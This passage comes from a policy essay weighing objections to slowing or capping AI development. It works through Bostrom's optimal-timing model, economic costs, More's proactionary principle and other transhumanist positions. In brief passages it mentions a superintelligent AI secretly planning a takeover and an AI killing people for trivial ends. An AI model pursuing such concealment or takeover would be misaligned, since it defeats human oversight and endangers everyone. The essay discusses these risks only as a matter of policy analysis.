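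Barten suggested that a separate group could campaign for delay, so that hostile AI researchers would not blame safety researchers. He also thought that the threat of regulation would push companies to spend more on safety. Kokotajlo said that he could change his mind if there were evidence for this, such as a study of how people respond. They disagreed partly about a question of fact that surveys could help settle.

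Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised similar objections in 2022. As Grace summarises them, a campaign to slow AI would mainly slow the United States and would discourage the most careful companies first, leaving the race to reckless ones. Coordinating the whole world to prevent this would be extremely hard. The campaign would also betray friends in AI companies whose goodwill helps to keep safety on the agenda. Alexander also presented the other side. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) version of his post compares the closeness between AI companies and safety researchers to oil executives and environmentalists going to the same parties, and notes that regulation effectively stopped genetically modified crops in the European Union and nuclear power in the United States.

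The fear that only careful developers will slow down is a good argument against voluntary pauses and against one country acting alone. As Barten pointed out, it is a weaker argument against a limit that binds everyone. It is weaker still against limits on chips, because reckless companies buy from the same few factories as careful ones. It would apply more strongly to a worldwide ban on research than to chip limits, because those who ignored the ban could do so with much less help from others.

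The veteran of the 1990s debates who answered Barten explained how a treaty might start an arms race. A government will hurry to keep up if it thinks its rivals are cheating, and may see a chance to get ahead and dominate them if it thinks they are obeying. Secrecy makes either belief harder to correct and leaves fewer outsiders able to spot a fatal mistake in a project. The more cautious teams might find their own mistakes and hold back, letting the least cautious finish first.

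This could also happen under a narrow or temporary limit, as long as countries can hide what they are doing. Some of the damage might come before any treaty. Another participant warned that governments might want to build AGI if they were told it could give one country a decisive advantage.

Grace reports another objection, that safety research is most useful just before dangerous AI exists, so developers should get as close to the danger as they can and then stop to work on safety. But this is only an objection to stopping now, and the plan would still need a way to make everyone stop later. She also reports the worry that regulators know too little about advanced AI to control it well. That is a stronger objection to rules about what an AI may do than to a limit on chips, which officials can count without understanding the software.

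### The cost of slower computing

Branwen, who conceded that slower growth would lead to deaths, also acknowledges economic harms in *Slowing Moore's Law*. He writes that regulating fabs would probably keep the price of processing power from falling below a certain level, which would hurt buyers in the developing world and makers of the small, cheap processors inside other products. Many businesses had also made plans that depended on Moore's law lasting another decade or more.

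The economic loss would start small and grow. If growth fell from 2 percent a year to 1.8 percent because computers stopped improving, the economy would be about 2 percent smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been, about 6 percent smaller after 30 years, and about 18 percent smaller after a century. The difference of 0.2 points is only an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher if AI would have sped up growth. With any such slowdown, though, a century of restraint would cost far more than a decade. Existing computers would keep working, so the economy would lose only future improvements.

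One of Grace's examples of how often societies hold technology back also shows the harm caution can do. American regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of those people a vaccine would have saved, since the trials might have failed.

The economic objection is strongest against a moratorium like Berglas's, which would deny faster chips to hospitals and schools as well as to AI companies. A cap on large training runs would do much less economic harm at first. The main loss would be whatever more capable AI might have done for medicine and the rest of the economy, although restrictions on chip research like those in MIRI's draft could cause further losses later.

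Supporters of control can answer that human extinction would be worse for the poor than slower growth, but delay may also raise the risk of extinction. Grace lists the argument that advanced AI would reduce other existential risks by more than it added. If those other risks amounted to 0.1 percent a year and safe AI would remove them, a 30-year delay would expose humanity to an extra risk of about 3 percent. The delay would make extinction less likely overall only if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

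## The transhumanist objection that delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, most of the people who died during each year of delay would otherwise have lived, and many transhumanists oppose slowing AI for this reason. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher better known for warning about AI, gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive if they care only about how long and how well they will live. He leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

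Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, so it makes sense to ask how risky the operation is and whether a better surgeon will be available later.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's annual risk of dying at about 0.07 percent, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

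Suppose a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. The expected remaining life is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years if x is below about 97 percent.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. People who face a constant death rate m live 1/m years on average, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

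x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀).

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and no change in quality, this gives the 97 percent above. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, m₁ would be 1/60 and the threshold would fall to about 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would rise to 67 percent.

The thresholds are this high largely because they compare launching with never launching, which few people want. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom and want an open-ended ban, seem to favour building it eventually. Asking how long to wait is therefore more useful than asking whether to launch at all.

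### How long to wait

In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch took place today, and let r be the rate at which the risk declines. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) After t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt), and the expected remaining life of someone alive today is

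(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk is already lower than that, the best time is immediately.

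If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives a target of 18.6 percent, which the risk reaches after 9.4 years. This matches the figure in Bostrom's table. Another year of research would then lower the risk by just under two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the loss from waiting would also be about two points.

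About 21 percent of people would die during the 9.4-year delay. But the average person's chance of surviving both the delay and the launch would rise from 50 to 64 percent, and their life expectancy from 700 to about 910 years. So even on purely selfish assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 50 percent should want a delay of several years.

The best delay is shorter if research is very fast or very slow. If a 50 percent risk fell by 90 percent a year, a delay of 1.7 years would be enough. If it fell by 1 percent a year, waiting would reduce it so little that it would be better to launch at once. Long delays are best when the risk is very high and falls slowly. One of the figures published for such a case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is wrong. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the table gives a delay of 14.3 years, but a reader noticed in the paper's online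 discussion that the formula gives 31.4.

The death rate in the model is a bigger problem. Bostrom assumes that everyone faces the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people. The real number is 62 million, or about 0.76 percent, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die much later. The model therefore makes the early years of waiting look more than three times as deadly as they are.

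With the real death rate, the same formula gives a delay that lasts until the risk falls to about 6 percent. That means waiting about 20 years instead of 9.4 if the initial risk is 50 percent, and about 11 years instead of eight months if it is 20 percent. These delays are slightly too long, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older, but correcting for this would still leave them much longer than the original figures.

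The real death rate also gives a rough test for any proposed limit. About 7.6 percent of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, so on the person-affecting view the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 7.6 percentage points. If the risk is 10 percent, the figure that Scher and colleagues cite, the delay would have to remove about three-quarters of it. At that level of risk, a delay of more than about 13 years could not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk. MIRI's draft treaty might last for decades, which would be justified on this view only if the risk were much greater than 10 percent. The test is biased towards the objection, because it assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive today and save everyone.

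### Impatience, better lives and caution

The calculation so far counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. Even this modest rate lowers the launch-or-never threshold from the better-known 97 percent to about 44 percent.

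Bostrom also considers that life after a successful launch might be twice as good as life today, and that people tend to be cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He models this caution with a curve from health economics on which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before.

The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Each row adds an assumption to the row above.

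| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Later life twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Caution about gambles | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the delay. If life after the launch is no better than life today, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the delay for a 50 percent risk from 10.4 to 12.5 years, because distant centuries matter less. If later life is twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

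All of these figures use the 2.5 percent death rate, so they probably understate the best delay. They also depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. People who agree on everything else could reasonably differ by decades on the best delay because they assume different rates.

### Pausing late instead of early

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can work only on theory and weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it in their research. Bostrom expects a burst of rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

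In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI is available, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI is available. If people could also choose how soon to reach AGI, the best plan would be to skip the five-year wait and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

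This counts against limits on computing progress in particular, because they lengthen the period before AGI, when an extra year adds the least safety on these assumptions. But the rates are invented for illustration, and the conclusion follows from them almost automatically. At a starting risk of 80 percent, the same scenario no longer favours hurrying.

A late pause also requires someone who can order it. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he admits that present leads are a few months at most. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle. Governments could do this much faster if they already knew where the chips were, so even someone who wants only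 a short, late pause has a reason to support tracking them in advance.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Several repeat the political objections, such as work moving to less careful countries and an overhang of chips or algorithms. He also warns that a pause that came too early might seem pointless afterwards, making people less willing to stop when it mattered. An exemption for national security might move AI research into the military, where there would be less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. A very long pause might last until ordinary home computers could run dangerous systems, which nobody could then control.

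He also explains how a brief moratorium could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Leaders might postpone the launch each time its date arrived, the way a swimmer who means to get into cold water keeps waiting another minute. This would be especially likely if the leaders were always healthy people with decades left to live. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but he worries about an international body that could choose the date freely.

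The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not recommend delaying forever, because the risk falls as time passes. A participant in the discussion of the paper had suspected that the model might recommend a delay of three years today, three more years next year, and so on. In the example that starts at 50 percent, the risk after one year is 45 percent and the remaining delay is 8.4 years.

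### Counting future generations

All of this rests on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, the loss from extinction also includes the lives of everyone who might have come later. Bostrom considered delay on that view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and now summarises the paper as arguing that even a very long delay in technology can in theory be worthwhile if it reduces existential risk.

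Because the future could be very long, a small increase in the chance of survival can outweigh a long delay. Suppose humanity would flourish for a billion years if it survived. A ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of that future, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay.

The impersonal view still limits the delay, because other disasters could end humanity in the meantime. Suppose again that those dangers add up to 0.1 percent a year and that superintelligence would remove them. This much smaller number replaces the individual death rate in the formula for waiting. If the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about 38 years, which brings the risk to just under 1 percent. When only existing people counted, the same case gave a delay of 9.4 years and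 a risk of 18.6 percent.

Most people probably hold a view somewhere in between, and even a small concern for future generations can greatly lengthen the best delay in the cases where the recommendation to hurry was strongest. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the delays for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Those people would expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

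Critics in the same discussion thought the person-affecting view was a bad guide to public decisions in any case. One pointed out that, under this view, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and that we might not be here if they had. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the view as a complete account of ethics, but included it in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each ethical theory has some influence over a decision. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in future millennia.

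The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Another participant defended the person-affecting view by citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not, when asked directly, rate human extinction as uniquely bad. The survey is relevant, but birth rates are weak evidence because someone who has no children may still want humanity to continue.

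### Growth is not worth as much as life

The economist Charles Jones studied a related trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI makes the economy grow faster but has a constant chance of wiping out humanity each year it runs. A planner maximising human welfare has to decide how long to run it. A chance of 1 percent a year, for example, comes to about 33 percent over 40 years.

Bostrom reports that how much risk a planner should accept depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. A second car, for example, improves a family's life less than the first one did. If the value of extra income falls quickly, a rich society gains little from more growth and should not risk its existence for it. But if AI also reduces ordinary mortality, the planner should accept a much greater total risk, because extra years of life lose their value much more slowly than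 extra money does.

Jones's model suggests that the prospect of higher incomes is a poor reason for a rich country to accept a serious risk of extinction. The transhumanist objection about lost lives is much stronger than the economic objection about lost growth, but only if superintelligence would extend life.

### Would superintelligence deliver the cure?

Bostrom assumes the 1,400 years without trying to show that superintelligence could provide them. He thinks it would greatly speed up medical research and lead to therapies that restore youthful health. That may be right, but he also says that systems just short of AGI would probably not reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and take time to reach the whole world. A superintelligence might shorten this process, but it would still have to find out how its treatments affect the human body over many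 years.

Suppose a safe superintelligence has only a 10 percent chance of providing rejuvenation, and people otherwise live for the usual 40 years. A successful launch then gives an average of 176 years, and the launch-or-never threshold drops from 97 to 77 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, the average is about 54 years and the threshold is 25 percent. For the risk that starts at 50 percent, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.5 years with a 10 percent chance of rejuvenation, and to 22 years with a 1 percent chance. The case for an early launch can therefore hold under considerable doubt about rejuvenation, but not under extreme doubt.

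The same arithmetic applies if the treatment works but only some people get it. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined that only 3,000 billionaires would get it, in which case the average person's life expectancy would barely change. The average also doesn't show who gains. If a tenth of the world received the treatment, the average would still be 176 years, but the other nine-tenths would have taken the risk of extinction for nothing. The billionaire scenario may be too gloomy, since new medicines have often become cheap, but universal access is still an assumption about politics as well as medicine.

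Some people may not want the treatment. Another reader doubted that most people want radically longer lives, as transhumanists do, and noted that many religious and conservative people find that wish repellent. Someone who places no value on extra years could still welcome a better life. If life became twice as good, the formula would justify a risk of up to 50 percent for that person in a choice between now and never. If life were no better, it would justify no risk.

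Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would greatly change how long a delay makes sense. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, because most people now alive could expect to live that long. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now and the initial risk is 80 percent. If medicine lowered death rates to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would lengthen from 6.3 to 18 years.

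A critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Replying to another comment, Bostrom wrote that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but he saw some hope that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. A cap on the largest training runs, with exceptions for medicine, would leave much of that research unaffected. A moratorium on faster chips would slow the research down, even though it is the best way to make a long delay tolerable.

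Another suggestion was cryonics, the practice of preserving people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Anyone who would accept a very high risk of death for a chance at centuries of life should also accept a very high chance that cryonics fails, and cryonics puts nobody else in danger. Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone signs up. This is a practical difficulty for cryonics, and it also suggests that few people want a longer life as badly as those who argue for haste assume.

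### Gambling with other people's lives

The best launch date differs from person to person. By the formula for waiting, someone with about six years left to live should want an immediate launch even at a 50 percent risk. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone, so that person loses almost nothing by waiting another year and could lose 60 years or more of life if the launch fails.

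Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that it favours haste. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many ethical theories give extra weight to the people who are worst off. He thinks anyone who replies that a 70-year-old has already had a full life is confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

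The study shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would endanger their grandchildren to live longer. Bostrom notes that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, and thinks the two concerns might roughly cancel out. This seems doubtful when the risk is extinction, because a grandchild has far more of a normal lifespan left to lose than a grandparent does.

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient risks only their own life and can refuse the operation, but people who reject superintelligence would face the same danger as those who want it. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that its model replaces the patient with a planner who adds up everyone's life-years. This leaves out much of what people want, including happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied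 that working out the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, but does not settle who that should be.

A worldwide limit also gives people no way to opt out of the delay, even if they are dying and would gladly accept the risk. But a delay imposes less on people than a failed launch would, because it leaves most of them with the lives they would have had anyway instead of killing them.

Another critic made the point with a thought experiment based on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. In the launch-or-never model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. The critic said the second option is arguably better because the survivors could have descendants, yet almost everyone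 would find it monstrous.

Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The figure is only the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and his later models account for more. He also thought that deliberately killing people might be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths were the same. This second argument might excuse a government that failed to stop a risky project, but it would be much less convincing from a company that launched a system it believed had a one in five chance of killing everyone.

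The models also assume that death is the worst possible outcome. One participant feared that a small group might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that machines would leave the powerful with no economic need for servants, though this would not stop anyone who enjoyed domination. If such outcomes are at all likely, a failed launch is worse than the models assume and the best delay is longer.

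Some people who might gain from faster AI development do not want it. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is older than most people alive and so closer to the group that should supposedly favour an early launch, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

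## The transhumanist objection from freedom and lasting stagnation

Some transhumanists would oppose a worldwide limit on computing even if it saved lives. Max More, a philosopher and cofounder of the Extropy Institute, answered Joy within weeks in the institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". He argued that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because people would lose the free search for knowledge and the chance to outgrow their present limits.

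Most of More's reply is less radical. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, and feared that a partial agreement would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred". Joy's reasoning reminded him of Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is a good bet because it requires little sacrifice and might earn an infinite reward. Relinquishment would also be a good bet if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the risk of extinction, but More thought neither condition held. He also wrote that coercion would turn Joy's plan from a utopian fantasy into a dystopia.

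Max More also argued for faster computing progress on safety grounds. He hoped people would absorb each advance into their bodies and organisations, so that AI never became a separate rival. This could work only if people can merge with machines about as quickly as the machines improve, and so far AI has improved much faster than brain implants.

His remark about mere survival is an objection to a permanent limit. Extinction would end the search for knowledge, so by his own values a 20-year pause that ended in safe AI would be far better than a launch that killed everyone. Survival would conflict with those values only if humanity stagnated permanently.

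### The Proactionary Principle

Max More later turned his objections into a general test for restrictions, in response to the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain in some form. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stricter Wingspread Declaration covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

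*The Proactionary Principle* (2005) puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict. To justify a cap on chips, a government would have to show that the harm from faster chips was both severe and reasonably likely. It would have to make its forecasts by explicit methods, listen to everyone affected and compare the cap with the alternatives, including doing nothing. Lost cures and lost growth would count as costs of the cap. Because chips also bring benefits, the government would have to discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. The cap could go no further than the probable harm justified, and something would have to trigger a review later, when conditions might have changed. (More announced nine component principles but listed ten.)

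Nobody can currently prove that superintelligence would be safe or that it would be deadly. The Wingspread rule would therefore require developers to stop, while More's would allow them to continue.

The Breakthrough Institute's essay *The Proactionary Principle* traces the precautionary principle to a German rule about conserving forests so that each generation would have as much wood as the last. Such a rule suits medicine and computing less well than it suits a resource people can use up, because keeping them as they are deprives later generations of improvements.

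More's test is easier to reconcile with limits on AI than it first appears. Nobody could adapt to extinction, and few people would call a 10 percent risk of it insignificant. He also gives irreversible effects priority over passing ones. But he puts known threats ahead of hypothetical ones and immediate threats ahead of distant ones, which favours curing today's diseases. He doesn't explain how to weigh these priorities against each other, so two people could apply his principle honestly and disagree about a cap on AI training.

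The principle also relies on learning from mistakes. More argues that a precautionary society would have had no X-rays, electricity or chlorinated water. Early X-rays burned some patients and doctors, and others learned from the injuries, but nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. The same problem affects More's preferred remedy, the common law, which makes people liable for the injuries they cause. A company that caused human extinction could not pay damages for it, and nobody would be left to sue.

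Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, point out that how much people want to know before acting likely depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Their example is fossil fuel companies, which profit from more production without bearing the full burden of the pollution. An AI company is in a similar position if it keeps the profits from a risky system while everyone shares the danger.

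In 2006, More still accepted a role for regulators and asked them to use his principle, though he also suggested industry standards, self-regulation and published scorecards as alternatives. He feared that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone. Negotiations seem more likely to produce looser rules, because the most reluctant country can refuse to sign until the others relax them. His fear makes more sense once a treaty is in force, if a single cautious country can then block any change.

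### What Kurzweil would give up

In his own reply to Joy, Kurzweil was more willing to restrict technology, but he rejected giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology, partly because research would go underground and partly because abandoning technological progress would be "economic suicide". He also argued that society can't keep useful technologies and give up dangerous ones, because the two are too entangled. Medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computer science. He took this argument from Kaczynski, who had concluded that society should give up all of these technologies.

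Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a proposal from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that engineers give up building machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. He also suggested a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. Self-copying machines would instead have to get the instructions from a secure central server that could withhold them. He wanted regulators to oversee the new technologies and police to use computer-assisted surveillance. So he did not object to coercion in principle, as long as the ban was narrow.

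Entanglement is a good reason to oppose a moratorium on all faster chips, but the fear that work would go underground hardly applies to chipmaking, because nobody can hide a modern fab. A fine-grained rule for AI might leave chips unrestricted and instead forbid systems that copy themselves to other computers without permission. But enforcing it would require detecting forbidden software, which is harder than counting chips.

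Kurzweil found the record of computer viruses somewhat reassuring because he thought they did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. He admitted that viruses rarely kill anyone, but expected people to respond far more vigorously to a threat that could. That may be true, but the people who defend computers had many successful attacks to learn from.

### Two versions of the Transhumanist Declaration

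Transhumanists on both sides can appeal to *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), the movement's statement of its beliefs. Its 22 authors, who included More and Bostrom, aimed to describe the future they hoped for and how to reach it. Several people and organisations have since revised the text.

Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) reproduces an older version of the Transhumanist Declaration. This version recommends openness to new technology over attempts to ban it, and states that losing the benefits through "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" would be tragic. It states that the extinction of intelligent life would be tragic too, and the word "unnecessary" allows that some prohibitions may be necessary.

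The current version of the Declaration, which the board of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ adopted in 2009, no longer contains the passage about bans. It makes reducing existential risks an urgent priority and mentions moral responsibilities to future generations. Opponents of control can still quote its call for policymakers to respect autonomy and individual rights. But the personal choices it defends, such as life extension, memory aids and cryonics, concern people's own lives and do not include a right to build superintelligence.

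Bostrom went further in his history of transhumanism. He thought that creating something that might destroy the human race, such as a superintelligent machine, could count as a crime against humanity if done without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features. Calling something a crime implies that somebody may use force to prevent it.

The Extropians' own principles leave less room for a limit on computing progress. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* lists "perpetual progress" among them, along with self-direction and an open society. Max More originally wrote "spontaneous order" instead of "open society", and Bostrom describes the change as a move away from libertarianism. An open society opposes authoritarian control and spreads power widely, but it can still have a nuclear regulator. Perpetual progress is harder to reconcile with a limit, especially a permanent one.

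### Permanent stagnation

An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes a future in which a misguided world government, or some other static social order, stops technological progress. He later called the broader category permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology within its reach. People might live quite comfortably in such a world, but Bostrom counts it as a catastrophe because of what they and all their descendants would miss.

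Not everyone finds this future terrible. On the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. asked why people couldn't accept a world that stayed much the same for more than 10,000 years, without AGI or uploading, and where everyone died within about a century of birth. H.F. acknowledged that even Yudkowsky would not go that far, and added in January 2024 that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic. Someone content with that world has little reason to fear that a limit will last too long, but most transhumanists would lose nearly everything they hope for.

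Hardly anyone asks for a permanent halt, so the practical worry is that a temporary limit will become permanent. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* considers the possibility that, in practice, the only options are racing to AGI and never building it. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) criticises More for implying a similar choice, in which people can only stop advanced AI or hurry towards its benefits.

A limit could last because it weakens the forces that would end it. Caplan argues that richer and freer neighbours helped bring down stagnant regimes, but a worldwide limit would leave no country ahead of the rest in computing. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* links political liberty to technological progress. If liberty does drive progress, and enforcing a limit requires enough surveillance to reduce liberty, AI safety research might also slow, so that the conditions for lifting the limit would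 take longer to meet.

The rules for ending a limit strongly affect how long it lasts, even when governments' preferences are the same. Suppose two governments review a limit every ten years, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of wanting to keep it. If the limit lapses unless both renew it, it has a 49 percent chance of surviving each review and only about a 3 percent chance of surviving five. If it continues unless both agree to end it, it has a 91 percent chance of surviving each review and a 62 percent chance of surviving five.

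MIRI's draft lets the United States and China each veto changes to the limits, so it is closer to an arrangement in which limits stay in place by default. More's principle would require a review but would not make the limit lapse, so it offers only partial protection against lasting stagnation. A limit that lapses by default, however, might end before AI is safe. Anyone who thinks extinction is much more likely than stagnation could reasonably accept the risk that the limit lasts too long.

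### Uploading might come last

A limit on chips could delay uploading much more than it delays AI, because an emulation has to copy the brain as it is, whereas programmers may find ways to run an AI with less computing power. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen notes that slower progress in software would have the opposite effect.

Suppose that emulation and AGI both need a thousand times as much computing power as is affordable now, or about ten doublings, and that chips double in power every 18 months. Emulation would then take 15 years. If better algorithms also halved the amount of computing AGI needed every 18 months, AGI would take seven and a half years. Now suppose a limit lengthens the doubling time for chips to three years. This would delay AGI by two and a half years, to ten, and emulation by 15 years, to 30.

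The example exaggerates the difference a little, because programmers could probably make emulations more efficient too. Uploading also requires scanning a brain in great detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and examining the slices under powerful microscopes, and then working out how its neurons connect. That may take longer than building fast enough chips, in which case a moderate limit on chips would not delay uploading.

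Some people would welcome the change of order. Branwen reports that many regard emulations as untrustworthy and dangerous enough to be an existential risk themselves, though others disagree. Transhumanists who hope to keep up with AI by enhancing or uploading their own minds would object, because a limit on chips could hold people back while AI continued to improve through better algorithms.

A narrower treaty could still restrict uploads. Aguirre estimates that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. An emulation at the bottom of Branwen's range needs 10¹⁸, or about a thousand H100s. MIRI's draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Unless the coalition made an exception, an uploaded person would have to live in a data centre open to inspectors. This problem is remote, but it concerns the freedom that transhumanists care about most.

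### An anarchist's limits

The anarchist William Gillis objects to control by programmers as well as by states. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Gillis (2018) defines transhumanism as freedom over one's own body. He regards the need for control as a trap, because it starts as a means to safety and becomes an end in itself. He compares AI to a gifted child, and says that trying to make it obedient is like raising a child by beating them into submission.

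Gillis thinks any AI trying to take over the world would have to keep its plans secret and predict human behaviour very well. He doubts it could predict people reliably, because human brains are so complicated, just as no central planner could work out what billions of people want. He therefore recommends a world in which groups share their discoveries and watch for anyone breaking away from the rest. This world would have "severe sanctions" against anything that looked like a route to uncontested power, but no governments, since a would-be tyrant could use them.

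It is unclear who would impose the sanctions. Somebody would have to decide that a large data centre was a route to uncontested power, and somebody would have to shut it down against its owner's will. If the neighbours did this instead of the police, the owner would still be coerced and would have no court to appeal to. Gillis objects more to secrecy and to states than to limits as such. A public register of large chip clusters might suit his plan, provided that its keepers could not rule over everyone else.

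### A duty to build superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Mindplex's transhumanist reply, *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), argues that companies, investors and armed forces want superintelligence too much for a petition to stop them. It also argues that if the West banned it, work would continue in China, in rogue states and among criminals, and that only good superintelligence could protect people from bad superintelligence. These are arguments against a Western ban rather than a worldwide ban that governments enforce.

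The writer also belongs to a group that believes creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic destiny and duty. Its members therefore feel obliged to oppose any ban. They hope ordinary humans will remain relevant, but their support for superintelligence does not seem to depend on this.

Even if people had such a duty, it would not be a reason to hurry, because mind children born in 2125 would inherit almost the same universe as those born in 2035. The duty clearly conflicts with a permanent ban, but with a temporary one only if that ban is likely to become permanent. The duty might even be a reason for caution, because the kind of AI Yudkowsky fears would be a poor heir. It would kill people to use their atoms for something trivial, such as paper clips.

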